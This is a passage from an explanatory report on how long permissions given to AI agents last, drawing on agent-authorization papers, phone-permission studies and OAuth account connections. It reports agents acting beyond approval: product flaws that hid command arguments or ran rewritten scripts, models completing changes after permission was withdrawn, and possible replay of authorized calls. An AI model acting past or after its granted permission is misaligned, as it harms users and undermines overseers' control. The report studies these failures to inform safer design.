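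The figure of 71 is probably the better guide to everyday use, since people don't usually write requests as complete specifications. Even so, the approach reduces the number of confirmations. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five, and a system that confirmed every call would have prompted the user each time. The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and every participating server incurs that cost. Each server also receives the text of the request, so a shop may learn things that the user meant only for the bank.

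PAuth's permissions don't carry over to later tasks. Paying another quarter of the balance next month requires a new signed request, as does a follow-up in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues point out that this encourages agents to plan further ahead and put more steps into each request. Users then approve fewer requests, but each one is longer to check. PAuth's security assumes that users review every task carefully, but the researchers did not run a user study to check this.

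PAuth is better at deciding whether an action belongs to a task than whether the task is over. The paper describes off-task calls that changed the details, used a different tool or skipped a condition, but no test in which an agent repeated a correct payment after finishing the task. The researchers warn that an agent could replay an authorized call from another session, and they leave each server to keep sessions apart.

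### When the clock and the work disagree

With a time limit, no one has to judge whether the task is finished, because the server writes an expiry time into the credential and rejects the credential after that time. Companies already issue temporary credentials to employees this way. The limit can still be too short or too long for the task.

Suppose Ben asks an agent to sort a folder of invoices. The job may take 20 minutes or 100, depending on how many invoices have errors. If the agent's credential expires before the job is done, Ben immediately renews it for the same length of time.

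| Length of each window | Job ends at 9:20 | Job ends at 10:40 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 renewal, access until 9:30 | 6 renewals, access until 10:45 |
| 1 hour | No renewals, access until 10:00 | 1 renewal, access until 11:00 |
| 4 hours | No renewals, access until 13:00 | No renewals, access until 13:00 |

A job of length *d* needs *n* = ⌈*d*/*w*⌉ windows of length *w*, where the brackets mean rounding up. Ben renews access *n* − 1 times, and the agent keeps it for *nw* − *d* after finishing. With one-hour windows and a 100-minute job, he renews once and the agent keeps access for an extra 20 minutes. Shorter windows generally reduce this extra time but interrupt Ben more often. If he is at lunch when a window expires, the work stops until he returns.

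Automatic renewal would remove the interruptions, but the software would have to determine whether the task was still running, which the time limit was supposed to make unnecessary. A product could instead end a grant when the task finishes or after four hours, whichever comes first. The time limit would then reduce the harm if the software failed to detect that the task was over. However, Ben would have to remember two ways the grant could end, and the button would need to list both.

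### Checking at the moment of the effect

Whether a permission ends with the task or at a set time, designers also have to decide when the product should check that it is still valid. An agent may read an approval, spend several minutes preparing an action and then carry it out. If the user withdraws the approval during those minutes, a check made at the beginning will miss the withdrawal.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, argues that the service should check permission in the same indivisible step as the change. The check must cover the exact action and confirm that the permission and the facts behind it are still current. In one example, an owner withdraws approval to publish a piece of software, but the software stays the same. A service that checks only whether the files have changed will publish it anyway.

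To show that real products have such problems, the paper collects 17 published security advisories about flaws in OpenClaw (an open-source personal agent), the code editor Cursor, and Claude Code. The vendors have since fixed these flaws. In 12 of the advisories, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. For example, Cursor showed the user a command while hiding some of its arguments, and OpenClaw sent a file to a machine other than the approved one. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. OpenClaw would run an approved script after someone had rewritten it, and would carry out a queued action after the owner had tightened the rules.

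Most of these 17 flaws concern breadth, and five concern lifetime. They show that a user could read a prompt carefully, approve it, and still get a different action. Thirteen come from OpenClaw, so the collection can't show how common such failures are across agents.

The paper also tests whether agents notice on their own that a permission has been withdrawn. Five models worked on 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the work, the approval was withdrawn or a fact it depended on changed. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without valid permission when the service did no checking of its own.

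| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. The first column partly reflects chance, since in some runs the agent had no way to discover the change. The status tool is a fairer test of whether an agent checks for changes. GPT-5.6 Sol consulted it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12. When there was a notice, the three strongest models almost always stopped. But a notice can arrive too late, and 12 of Qwen's 15 failures in that column happened because it sent its change before any notice could reach it.

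When the service checked permission as it made each change, no unauthorized change went through with any model. The experiment's design guaranteed this, because the service applied the same rule the researcher used for scoring. The result is still a good reason to put the check in the service rather than rely on the agent to keep track of its permissions.

A gap remains when one company holds the approval and another makes the change. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the first company issues a single-use reservation for the exact action, and the second accepts it until it expires. If the user withdraws permission in between, the reservation may still work, which is Ben's problem on a much smaller scale. A shorter reservation narrows the gap but causes more legitimate actions to fail. In a test under heavy load, almost no actions finished within a 100-millisecond reservation. With ten seconds,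 all of them did, as long as they didn't compete to change the same record.

### What withdrawal can miss

The gap is longer when the agent has already handed work to something else. Suppose Ana approves an email on Monday for delivery on Friday, then disconnects the assistant on Wednesday. If the mail service has already accepted the message, it may send it without checking the assistant's credential again. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem for queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations, helper agents with their own credentials, and webhooks, which are automatic calls that one service makes to another when something happens.

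They explain why the usual signs that an agent has stopped are weaker than they look.

| Sign | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges a cancellation | It accepted or attempted the cancellation | Work already under way may finish |
| The agent's program closes | That program has stopped | Remote jobs and schedules may continue |
| A service revokes a credential | That credential no longer works there | Other credentials derived from it, and jobs already accepted, may still work |

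The standards that connect agents allow work to continue after it has been cancelled. *Airlock* (2026) notes that under the Model Context Protocol, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, guarantees only an attempt to cancel. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found similar gaps in widely used frameworks for building agents, where an action could still take effect after a user had cancelled the run or it had timed out.

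Two people may rely on the same helper agent, and one person's withdrawal shouldn't stop the other's work, so cancelling everything that an agent has started isn't a full solution either. Zhu and Wang therefore track whose permission supports each piece of work. When someone withdraws permission, every service that could still act on it has to install a block, and the system accounts for any messages in transit between services. If a service can't confirm its state, the system reports the result as unknown.

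In a small simulated test, a scheduled action still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that retired the permission without blocking it at the receiving service. Retiring the permission and blocking it there stopped the action in two other runs. This method needs every service involved to cooperate, which a consumer product can't assume. But when a user presses "disconnect", a product could at least list the emails and jobs still waiting and show which ones it can't stop.

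Scheduled work also makes the end of a task harder to define. "Summarize my inbox every morning" has no set end date, so a task grant that lasts as long as the job is a standing grant in practice. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* proposed a fresh permission for each run. This limits what the agent can do between runs, but the instruction that creates those permissions stays in force until the user cancels it.

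### Whose idea of the end?

All of these experiments test how reliably software enforces rules that a researcher has written about what a task permits and, sometimes, what ends it. The results are mostly good, and they suggest that designers could build task grants for well-specified jobs now. They don't show that users would set the same limits.

"Allow for this task" doesn't specify when the task of arranging Ana's trip ends, and several answers are reasonable. The assistant might treat the task as complete when the airline confirms the booking. Ana might expect it to watch for a schedule change, or to find the receipt when she claims her expenses a month later. Or she might think its access to her mailbox ended as soon as it found her frequent-flyer number.

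No study appears to have asked users when a task grant ends and compared their answers with what the software does. The closest work examines related questions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged whether an agent's answers were correct, but the researchers had told them to imagine returning after the agent had finished. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) counts stopping too early as a failure, but it grades the final state of simulated businesses and mailboxes, so researchers, not users, decide what counts as complete.

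*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) contains a small hint that the end of a task isn't obvious. A language model played the customer in its experiments, and the researchers had to add an instruction that giving consent doesn't complete the task and that the customer should wait until the agent had reported the actual outcome. This evidence comes from a model in a benchmark rather than from people, but a person who presses "allow" and closes the laptop could make the same mistake.

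## What phone users understand about how long a permission lasts

Researchers have tested what phone users know about app permissions since at least 2012. Once a user presses "allow", an app, like an agent, can use the permission later without asking again.

Most of the phone studies are about breadth, such as which data an app can read. Fewer are about lifetime, and many of those measure what users expect or want rather than what they know. Suppose Ben lets a restaurant app use his location at lunch. Researchers could test his knowledge of lifetime by asking whether the app can still read his location that night. They could also ask whether he expects the app to do so, or whether he would want to stop it. Ben might know that the app can check his location at night but assume that it doesn't, and object when he learns that it does.

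### How "allow" has changed

Phone makers have changed what "allow" means several times, so a result from one system may not hold for the next. The dates in the table come from *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) and *Effect of User Expectation on Mobile App Privacy* (Mendes, Brandão and colleagues).

| System | When the phone asks | How long "allow" lasts |
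|---|---|---|
| Android 5.1 and earlier | Before installation, for all permissions together | Until the user removes the app |
| iOS 6 (2012) and Android 6 (2015) | When the app first needs the data | Until the user changes the setting |
| iOS 11 (2017) and Android 10 | The same, with a separate choice about location in the background | Until the user changes the setting |
| Android 11 (2020) | The same, with "Only this time" for location, microphone and camera | For "Only this time", usually until shortly after the user leaves the app |

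The systems in the second row replaced a long list with a short question at a relevant moment. They also made the standing grant harder to notice, because a question that appears during a task can seem to apply only to that task.

### Breadth: what the app can do

Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the oldest of these systems in *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (2012). According to *Making Smartphone Application Permissions Meaningful for the Average User* (2019), they found that only 17% of users were aware of the list of permissions at installation, and only 3% had some understanding of what it meant. Mendes and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of 85 respondents in the 2012 study could identify what the permission to read the phone's status did. These figures are about a screen that Android has since replaced, and none concerns how long a permission lasts.

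Shen and colleagues tested the later system, in which the phone asks while the app is running. Between June and September 2018, they collected the permission settings of 4,636 Android users through an app they had published. They also interviewed 20 people. From April 2019 to May 2020, they surveyed another 1,559 people online, of whom 359 answered questions about what permissions allow and 1,200 made decisions about invented apps.

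In the comprehension test, each respondent saw a real permission request, such as "Allow [App] to record audio?", and ticked everything they thought the app could do once they had agreed. The options were the correct answers, a few wrong ones, "None of these" and "I do not know". Each person answered four such questions, drawn at random from ten, according to the supplement to *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*

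Only 6.1% of the 359 respondents got all four questions completely right. That figure overstates how confused they were on any single question, since someone with an even chance of getting each one right would get all four right only 6.25% of the time (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). On Android, the share of fully correct answers ranged from 8.3% for contacts to 80.5% for location.

Respondents both underestimated and overestimated what permissions let an app do. About three quarters of those who saw the "make and manage phone calls" request did not know that it also let the app read the phone's unique ID, which can be used for tracking. More than 60% of respondents on each type of phone ticked at least one thing the app could not do. For example, 37% thought that permission to use the camera also let an app read existing pictures.

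These misunderstandings may affect what people allow. In one invented scenario, an app for finding shared rides asked for access to the calendar. Among Android users, 58% of those who understood the permission allowed it, compared with 66% of those who did not. The researchers made six such comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

### Lifetime: whether access continues

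Two questions in the same survey relate closely to how long a permission lasts, because they cover what an app can do after the user switches to something else.

| Permission | What the request said | Share who knew that access continues in the background |
|---|---|---|
| Location, iPhone | It offered "Always Allow" and a choice limited to use of the app, and the question assumed "Always Allow" | 83% |
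| Microphone, Android | "Allow [App] to record audio?" | 63% |
| Microphone, iPhone | "[App] would like to access the microphone" | 53% |

Shen and colleagues contrast the 83% with a 2013 study in which only 17% of users knew that background apps could have the same abilities as apps on the screen. They conclude that better notices help people understand. The two studies asked different questions about different phones, so the 66-percentage-point gap is a poor measure of how much the wording helped. The microphone results are a closer comparison because they come from the same survey and use the same question format. They also suggest that showing the choices side by side in a dialog helps. But the word "Always" gave iPhone users a strong hint, and people may have heard more about location tracking than about background recording.

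A person could answer these questions correctly and still be wrong about when the permission ends. Someone who knows that an app can record in the background might think the app loses the permission when the phone restarts. The survey had no question about whether an app would still have the permission the next day or the next month.

In a survey by Primal Wijesekera and colleagues, 33% of participants did not know that approving an app's first request covered all its future uses of the same data. These people had used Android for an average of five years, so experience had not taught them this. This is the most direct finding on how long a permission lasts, and the only figure here for how many people mistook a standing permission for a more limited one. It comes second-hand from *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026), a paper on apps that exploit people with limited literacy, which does not give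 the question's wording. A small change in wording could change the figure considerably.

People can also be wrong about when a permission starts. For years, Android phones gave apps built for older versions of Android all their permissions at installation, even if the phone normally asked later. Shen and colleagues showed 180 Android users the installation notice for such an app, and 38.3% wrongly expected the app to ask again during use. In interviews, seven of ten Android users made the same mistake. They could have pressed "Accept" thinking they would make the real decision later. Among the 4,636 users whose settings the researchers collected, 61.8% had at least one of these older apps. Google has since limited such apps by requiring new apps and updates to support later versions of Android.

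In *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, Micinski and colleagues (2017) approached the question of how long a permission lasts by studying what people expect an app to do. They first examined 150 popular apps and found that the apps used the camera and microphone almost entirely in response to user actions, but used contacts and location both in response to user actions and in the background. They then showed 961 people slideshows of an invented app. Each slideshow had two short scenes, such as launching the app or tapping a button, and after each scene participants said whether they expected the app to use the microphone, location or contacts.

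Participants were much more likely to expect an app to use data after a related tap than in the background. Seeing the app use data once after a tap did not lead them to expect background use later. They were more likely to expect both kinds of use if the app asked for permission when it launched. The researchers suggest that a request at launch better conveys that the app could use the data at any time.

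This result is in tension with Google's advice to app programmers. Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions* recommends asking when the user starts to use the feature that needs the data. A request at that moment makes the reason for the permission clear, but it may also suggest that the permission is only for the action at hand, when it actually lasts until the user changes it. Micinski and colleagues recommend a separate request for background use, possibly at launch. Android 10 and later treat background location as a separate permission.

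Phone users seem to want this information. Shen and colleagues gave the 1,200 survey respondents extra facts about an app, such as its rating or how many other people had granted the permission. Respondents found it most helpful to know whether the app would use the data while they were not using the app.

### Whether the first answer still holds later

A standing grant works well if people would give the same answer every time they were asked. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones for a week. The phones recorded every time an app used a permission. They ran Android 4.1, which asked for permissions only at installation.

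The phones logged 27 million requests in the week. In 75% of them, the user had no sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off. At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots from moments when an app had requested sensitive data. They would have blocked 35% of 423 such requests, most often because they saw no reason for the app to need the data. Wijesekera and colleagues argued that asking only at first use, as iPhones already did, would not solve this. A user might sensibly agree the first time and later be surprised to find the app using the data in other circumstances.

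Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues tested that argument in a larger study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017). They analyzed answers from 131 people who had used modified Android 5.1 phones for at least 20 days in early 2016. About once a day, the phone told the user that an app had just requested some data and asked whether they would have allowed it. Because the answers changed nothing on the phone, the researchers could treat a person's first answer about an app and a type of data as permanent, then check whether later answers agreed.

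| Participants | Share of participants | Later answers that agreed with the first (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Those who allowed nearly everything or denied nearly everything | 53% | 93.3% |
| Those who decided case by case | 47% | 64.5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 84.6% |

Asking once looks fairly good in the overall figure, mostly because half the participants gave nearly the same answer to everything. For people who decided case by case, the first answer was wrong about a third of the time. About half of these errors would have let an app take data that the person later wanted to protect, and the rest would have blocked an app from something the person later wanted it to do.

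Mendes and colleagues ran a similar study on Android 9, and some of their results differed. From July 2020 to May 2021 they lent phones to 93 people in Portugal, most of them students, for at least a week each. A permission manager on the phones asked participants about each request, enforced the answer, and reused it for 30 minutes before asking again. Participants answered 65,261 requests, and in 15% of them they denied an app a permission they had earlier allowed it. Android's own system would have allowed those requests.

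The 15% and the 15.4% error rate in the 2017 study measure different things, although the researchers describe them as identical. The 2017 figure also includes cases where the first answer would have blocked too much. The 15% is a share of all answers, including those given before the person had approved anything, so the share of changed minds must have been higher among requests that came after an approval.

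Mendes and colleagues also asked participants whether they expected each request, given what they were doing with the phone. Participants expected about 60% of requests from visible apps and about 34% of those from background apps, but they allowed the two at similar rates, 68% and 62%. Visibility affected people's decisions more in the earlier studies by Wijesekera and colleagues. The Mendes sample was young and technical, with more than half the participants in computing, which may explain part of the difference.

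All of these field studies measured preferences or surprise, so they don't show how many people misunderstand how long a permission lasts. Someone who denies a request on Thursday after allowing it on Monday may have known that Monday's answer would be permanent on an ordinary phone. The results do show that a standing grant often fails to match what people want, which makes a mistake about how long it lasts more serious.

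One response is to ask again only when circumstances have changed. In the 2017 study, a model that learned from people's earlier decisions predicted their answers 96.8% of the time. *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)* (2018) reports that this approach cut errors by 75% in a later field test with 37 people. The approach would reduce unwanted access, but users couldn't say in advance when a permission would end, because it would end whenever the model detected a new context.

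### When "Only this time" ends

Android 11 introduced an "Only this time" option, which sounds like a one-time grant, for apps that ask for location, the microphone or the camera. According to Android Developers, the app can use the data while it is on the screen and for "a short period of time" after the user moves it to the background. If the app has started a foreground service (a background job that shows a constant notification), its access continues until that job stops. A navigation app could therefore keep access for the length of a drive.

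CommonsWare, a publisher of books for Android programmers, tried the button around the time Android 11 came out. The table combines the official description with the results CommonsWare reported in *Permission Permutations*.

| What the user does after choosing "Only this time" | Can the app still use the data without asking? |
|---|---|
| Keeps using the app | Yes, as often as it likes |
| Switches to another app | Yes, for a short time |
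| Switches away while a foreground service is running | Yes, until the service stops |
| Leaves with the Back button and reopens the app | Yes |
| Swipes the app away and reopens it at once | Yes |
| Swipes the app away and reopens it after a delay | No |
| Withdraws the permission in the phone's settings | No, and Android closes the app |

CommonsWare's *Android R One-Time Permission Expiration Sometimes Kills Alarms, Jobs, More* (2020) describes another test, in which the short time in the second row was less than a minute. The programmer first thought the permission lasted as long as the app kept running, but revised that view after more testing.

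In the terms used for agents, Android's "Only this time" option is a session grant with a short timeout. Vannet, in *Add killed delay param to startOneTimePermissionSession*, describes a "one-time permission session" that ends when an app has been inactive for a set time, with a separate delay after the app has closed. The delay after closing is five seconds by default in a copy of the code that the e Foundation hosts, and phone makers can change it. After the user taps the option once, an app can record, stop and record again before the session ends.

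There appears to be no published test of when ordinary users think "Only this time" ends. A few people who know phones well have commented on it, but they disagree. Android Central's *Android 11 features we love* said that the permission ends when users close the app, not when they move it to the background. That is longer than the official description, unless a foreground service is running. A blog post, *Understanding Android's One-Time Permissions and Their Privacy Implications* (2025), took the documentation to mean that closing the app ends access immediately, and described a phone's different behavior as puzzling. A tester for the messaging app Briar expected the permission to end much sooner. The tester chose the one-time option while adding one contact, then began adding a second and expected another prompt. The resulting bug report, Briar's *Android 11*, lists the missing prompt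 as a fault. To the tester, "this time" meant one contact, which is close to a task grant.

These anecdotes can't show how common each belief is, partly because people write about a permission mostly when it surprises them. But they show that the label has at least three sensible readings, and a survey that offered only "once" and "always" as answers would miss the differences.

In OpenHarmony, an open-source operating system, "Allow this time only" also stays valid while the app's widget is visible on the home screen, according to GitCode's *Requesting One-Time User Authorization*. The Firefox browser removes a tab's temporary permissions along with the tab, according to its code on Mozilla's Searchfox. Chrome's one-time permission has a timeout, and Chromium's *Make one time permission timeout finch-configurable* lets the company adjust it. A person who learned the length of Chrome's permission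 by experience could therefore be wrong after an update. Many people also expect clearing a browser's stored data to clear its lasting permissions, but several browsers have kept some of them.

### Whether people go back and withdraw permissions

The evidence suggests that most users don't regularly review their permissions, so a mistake about how long a permission lasts may go uncorrected. In the interviews by Shen and colleagues, 16 of 20 people found the permission settings without help, but only two reviewed them regularly and eight said they never would. When they looked at the settings during the interview, five quickly noticed permissions they hadn't expected. One asked why WhatsApp had access to their location.

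Users who know they can withdraw a permission may still not do it. Of the 180 Android users who saw the notice for an older app, 80% knew they could change its permissions later. But among the roughly 2,900 people in the settings data who had such an app, only one had withdrawn a permission from it. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), 57.9% of participants had never removed a permission. They saw no reason to, did not know how, or had never thought about it. The last two groups matter most here, since people who are happy with a permission have nothing to correct.

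*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017) followed 157 people with Android 6 or later for six weeks, asking for their reasons right after each decision. They accepted 84% of requests, and a common reason for denying one was that they could change the decision later. Users usually notice a refusal because some feature stops working, which gives them a reason to return to the settings. They have no similar prompt to revisit an approval that has lasted too long.

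Android 11 and later automatically reset an app's sensitive permissions if the user hasn't opened the app for a few months. This helps with forgotten apps, but an app that the user opens every week can still keep a permission from two years ago.

### What carries over to agents

The problem of the first answer also applies to agents. Phones and agents both make too many requests for a person to answer each one, so both rely on grants that continue after the user has stopped paying attention. On phones, Wijesekera and colleagues counted 213 sensitive requests an hour per user in 2015. The finding by Micinski and colleagues is also relevant, because an agent typically asks in the middle of a task, just before one specific action. If people take the permission to be about that action, they may not realize that an "always allow" button on the same screen also covers later ones.

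The comparison with phone apps is weaker when it comes to what the software may do with a permission. An app has a fairly fixed set of functions. A weather app with access to location may check it at surprising times, but the permission won't lead the app to take on unrelated tasks. An agent chooses new actions as it goes. With a standing grant to read Ana's mailbox, an assistant could look for a frequent-flyer number this week and collect evidence for a rent dispute next month, and neither Ana nor the company that made the assistant would have had the second use in mind when she agreed. Apps can change too, since an update can add functions and a company can find new uses for data it already has. But those changes come from the developer, while an agent's next action may depend on an email from a stranger.

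This difference probably makes the first answer a worse guide for agents than for apps. On phones, people who decided case by case changed their answers about a third of the time, even though the app and the type of data stayed the same. With an agent, the purpose can change as well. But people may object less to an agent's later uses, because an agent usually acts on something the user has asked for, while much of what apps do in the background serves the developer. We can't tell from the phone studies which effect is larger.

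The difference also affects how well the tests transfer to agents. Shen and colleagues could write an answer key for questions about breadth because each phone permission controls a short list of abilities. No one could list everything an agent can do if it can run any command on a computer. Researchers could still score questions about lifetime by checking whether the agent may continue to act without asking.

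Android users see the same permission dialog in every app for years, whereas "don't ask again" can mean different things within a single coding agent. If a third of Android users with five years' experience misunderstood an approval, there is little reason to expect new users of an agent to do better. Many users of coding agents are programmers, who may understand permissions more readily, but the Briar tester and the CommonsWare writer were also technical.

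Habits from one system can also mislead people in the other. On a phone, "Only this time" covers everything an app does during a visit, while "Allow Once" in a coding agent covers one tool call. Someone who expects the agent's permission to work like the phone's will see more prompts than expected, which is annoying but safe. The risk is greater for someone used to coding agents who expects a phone permission to cover a single action, because the app may still be able to use the microphone after the first recording ends.

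## Standing access to accounts and payments

A phone's permission settings control what an app can do on that phone. When Ana connects her Gmail account to an assistant, Google records the grant on its own servers, and the assistant can use the account even when her phone and laptop are off. This is a standing grant, even if she only wanted help with one trip.

### How a connected account works

With OAuth, the assistant can use the account without learning Ana's password. A typical connection works like this:

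1. Ana presses "Connect" in the assistant, which sends her browser to Google with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. Google asks her to sign in, then shows a consent screen with the assistant's name and those permissions.
3. If she agrees, Google sends her browser back with a short-lived code. The assistant's server exchanges the code for an access token and a refresh token.
4. The assistant includes the access token in every request for her mail. This token expires quickly, often after about an hour.
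5. When it expires, the assistant sends Google the refresh token and receives a new access token. Ana sees no prompt.
6. The connection ends when Ana revokes it, either in the assistant or in her Google account. Google may also cancel a refresh token itself, for example after a long period of disuse.

The permissions requested through OAuth, called "scopes", specify only what the access allows, such as reading mail but not sending it. How long the access lasts depends on the tokens, which Ana never sees. The table follows one connection whose access tokens last an hour.

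| Time | Event | Can the assistant read new mail? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | Ana connects her mailbox | Yes |
| Monday, 11:00 | The access token expires and the assistant gets another | Yes |
| Monday, 11:20 | Ana closes the chat | Yes |
| A month later | The assistant uses the refresh token again | Yes |
| The day after that | Ana disconnects the account | No, except that an access token issued earlier may work for up to an hour |

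Closing the chat doesn't end the assistant's access to the user's Google account, because the assistant's company stores the tokens separately from the conversation and Google receives no notice that the chat has closed. This may matter little with an ordinary chatbot, which reads mail only when the user asks for something. But a personal agent that works in the background can keep using the connection after the chat closes.

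### Permissions on top of the connection

ChatGPT adds its own permission settings to each connection. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a prompt may offer "Allow once", "Allow low-risk actions" or "Always allow". The second option approves the current action and future low-risk actions through the same account. It is a standing permission, but its label describes only the kind of action, so a user could easily take it to mean "allow the low-risk actions in this job".

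Tightening these settings doesn't end the connection. If Ana switches from "Allow read actions" to "Always ask", ChatGPT will ask before it reads her mail, but Google's grant remains. To end it, she has to use a separate control, "Disconnect". OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* warns that disconnecting one account may leave others active and doesn't automatically delete conversations, saved files or memories.

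Users also have limited control over how broad the access is when they connect an account. ChatGPT lets them choose which Google apps to include, but they must approve every permission requested for those apps. Ana could leave out her calendar, for example, but she would have to approve all the requested email permissions to connect her mail.

These connections matter more with dots, the personal agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot can keep working between conversations, and the user decides what it may do alone and can pause it at any time. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that dots use ChatGPT's existing app controls and that users can write their own rules about which actions need approval. When a dot does background research without being asked, its tools are read-only, so it can't send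 messages or change anything in the connected apps.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes a December post in which OpenAI described its dots, which are AI agents, as "less likely to ask for permission you've already given". Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but they also give users fewer reminders that a dot still has access.

Since December 2, dots have also been able to access accounts by signing in to websites with saved passwords, after the user approves the login. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the dot stays signed in until the website's session expires or the user clears the cookies. This gives "session" yet another meaning, because each website sets how long a login lasts. A user who approves one login to check a delivery could leave the dot signed in to the shop for weeks.

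Meta's agent, Muse, makes it easier to see how long a permission lasts. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that Muse needs approval for every purchase, but that users can choose whether it may do other tasks without asking, and for how long. Users can let it read email but not send any, disconnect a service at any time, and see a record of every permission they have approved. If these controls work as described, a user who forgets a permission can at least find it in that record.

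But connecting an account to Muse is still a standing grant. Muse reviews connected email without being asked, looking for anything important, and Mint's *Meta launches Muse AI agent* reports that it keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta also connects Facebook, Instagram and Threads automatically if the user has them in the same Accounts Center, its shared settings page, so some users will have accounts connected without pressing "Connect" for each one.

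Muse's default setting is "ask for some actions", according to Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*. The reviewer suggested considering "always ask" instead, because the default relies on Meta's AI to judge which actions are low-risk. Some users have set up a separate Gmail account for their agent, which limits what a forgotten connection can expose, regardless of how long the user thinks the connection lasts.

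### Whether people know what they have connected

The best evidence on forgotten connections predates these agents. Balash, Wu and colleagues surveyed 432 Google users in March and April 2021 for *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021). Of these, 89% recalled using their Google account to sign in to another service, and 52% recalled giving an outside app access to data in the account.

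The researchers then invited people back for a second survey and compared their memories with Google's list of apps that had access to their accounts. In this survey, 214 participants installed a browser extension that read the list. Two thirds of them (143) had at least one such app. The apps had held access for an average of 285 days, and one had held it for almost seven years.

| Finding | People |
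|---|---|
| Had not recalled connecting an app, or were unsure, but had one | 52 of 95 |
| Could not recall authorizing at least one of the apps they were shown | 47 of 143 |
| Had not known that at least one of those apps could use their Google data | 70 of 143 |
| Rarely or never reviewed which apps had access | 115 of 143 |
| Wanted to remove at least one app | 62 of 143 |

The second and third rows cover up to three apps per person: the newest, the oldest and one chosen at random. People recalled their oldest app more often than their newest (81% vs. 74%), though the difference was not statistically significant. Time alone therefore doesn't explain why people forgot apps. Many people used their oldest app often, which would have helped them remember it.

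Forgetting a connection is different from misunderstanding how long it lasts, since someone might know that access continues until they withdraw it and still forget that they granted it. The clearest evidence of misunderstanding comes from written comments by several participants who had deleted an app from their phone and were surprised that it still had access to their Google account. They had assumed that deleting the app ended the permission, just as a ChatGPT user might assume that closing a chat does. Balash and colleagues don't report how many people made this mistake.

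After seeing the list, about half the participants said they would change their settings. These were intentions, stated just after a survey about privacy, so fewer participants probably removed anything. The sample was also younger than the general population and excluded people unwilling to install the extension.

Respondents gave somewhat inconsistent answers about future prompts. Asked how often they would want to reapprove apps, 59% chose once a year and 29% once a month. But 53% agreed that an app should seek approval each time it accessed their account. An email program that checks for new messages every few minutes would then prompt them hundreds of times a day. These answers suggest that people want more control, but they are weaker evidence that people would accept the interruptions.

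Balash and colleagues suggest ending access automatically when people stop using an app. In their data, people who had used an app within the past month had much lower odds of wanting to remove it. This would work less well for a proactive agent. If Muse checks Ana's mail every morning, the connection will never look unused, even if she hasn't opened Muse since the spring. It would be better to count from the last time she asked the agent for something or read its work.

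### What people think a connection covers

People also misjudge how much a connection allows. In *Cognitive Disconnect*, Robinson and Bonneau (2014) studied the permissions that websites received when people logged in with Facebook. They showed 600 online workers real permission messages, with the website's name replaced by a fictional company's, and asked what the site would be able to do. About half saw a message about reading data from their profile, and the others saw one about posting to it.

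On average, participants correctly identified the read permissions 80% of the time, but the posting permissions only 26% of the time. The requests for read permissions listed specific kinds of data, while the posting request covered eight abilities but said only that the site would like to "post to Facebook for you". Over half of participants knew that the site could publish to their wall, but only 9% knew that it could add and change photos. When the researchers raised this grouping with Facebook, the company replied that the broader set was easier for users to understand.

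Robinson and Bonneau compare these results with the 50% that random guessing would produce. This comparison makes the 26% seem more surprising than it is, because people who read a short, vague message probably left most boxes unticked. The result still shows that they mistook a broad permission for a narrow one.

A second survey, of 300 people, changed the name of the site but kept the same posting message. When the site was the photo service Flickr, 22% thought it could add photos, compared with 9% for the fictional company. For the travel site TripAdvisor, 25% expected it to post their location, compared with 13% for the fictional company. Participants inferred the permission from the site's purpose, which had no effect on what Facebook allowed. This inference is even less useful with a general-purpose agent, whose purpose can change with each task.

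In a third survey, most of the 100 participants did not realize that a site with access to their photos could see albums they had restricted to friends or to themselves. The album restrictions and the site's access looked related but worked independently, much like ChatGPT's approval settings and the underlying connection.

An earlier laboratory experiment, *My Profile Is My Password, Verify Me!*, found better understanding, with 88% of participants broadly aware of what data Facebook would share. They probably had not read the dialogs, but they seem to have known from experience what Facebook logins involved. *User Perception of Facebook App Data Access* (2016) found that people generally knew too little about what apps could access, and that their understanding improved after they saw more information. These results are compatible if people know the general arrangement but not the details.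 All of these results concern what a connection covers, not how long it lasts.

### Asking people to renew consent

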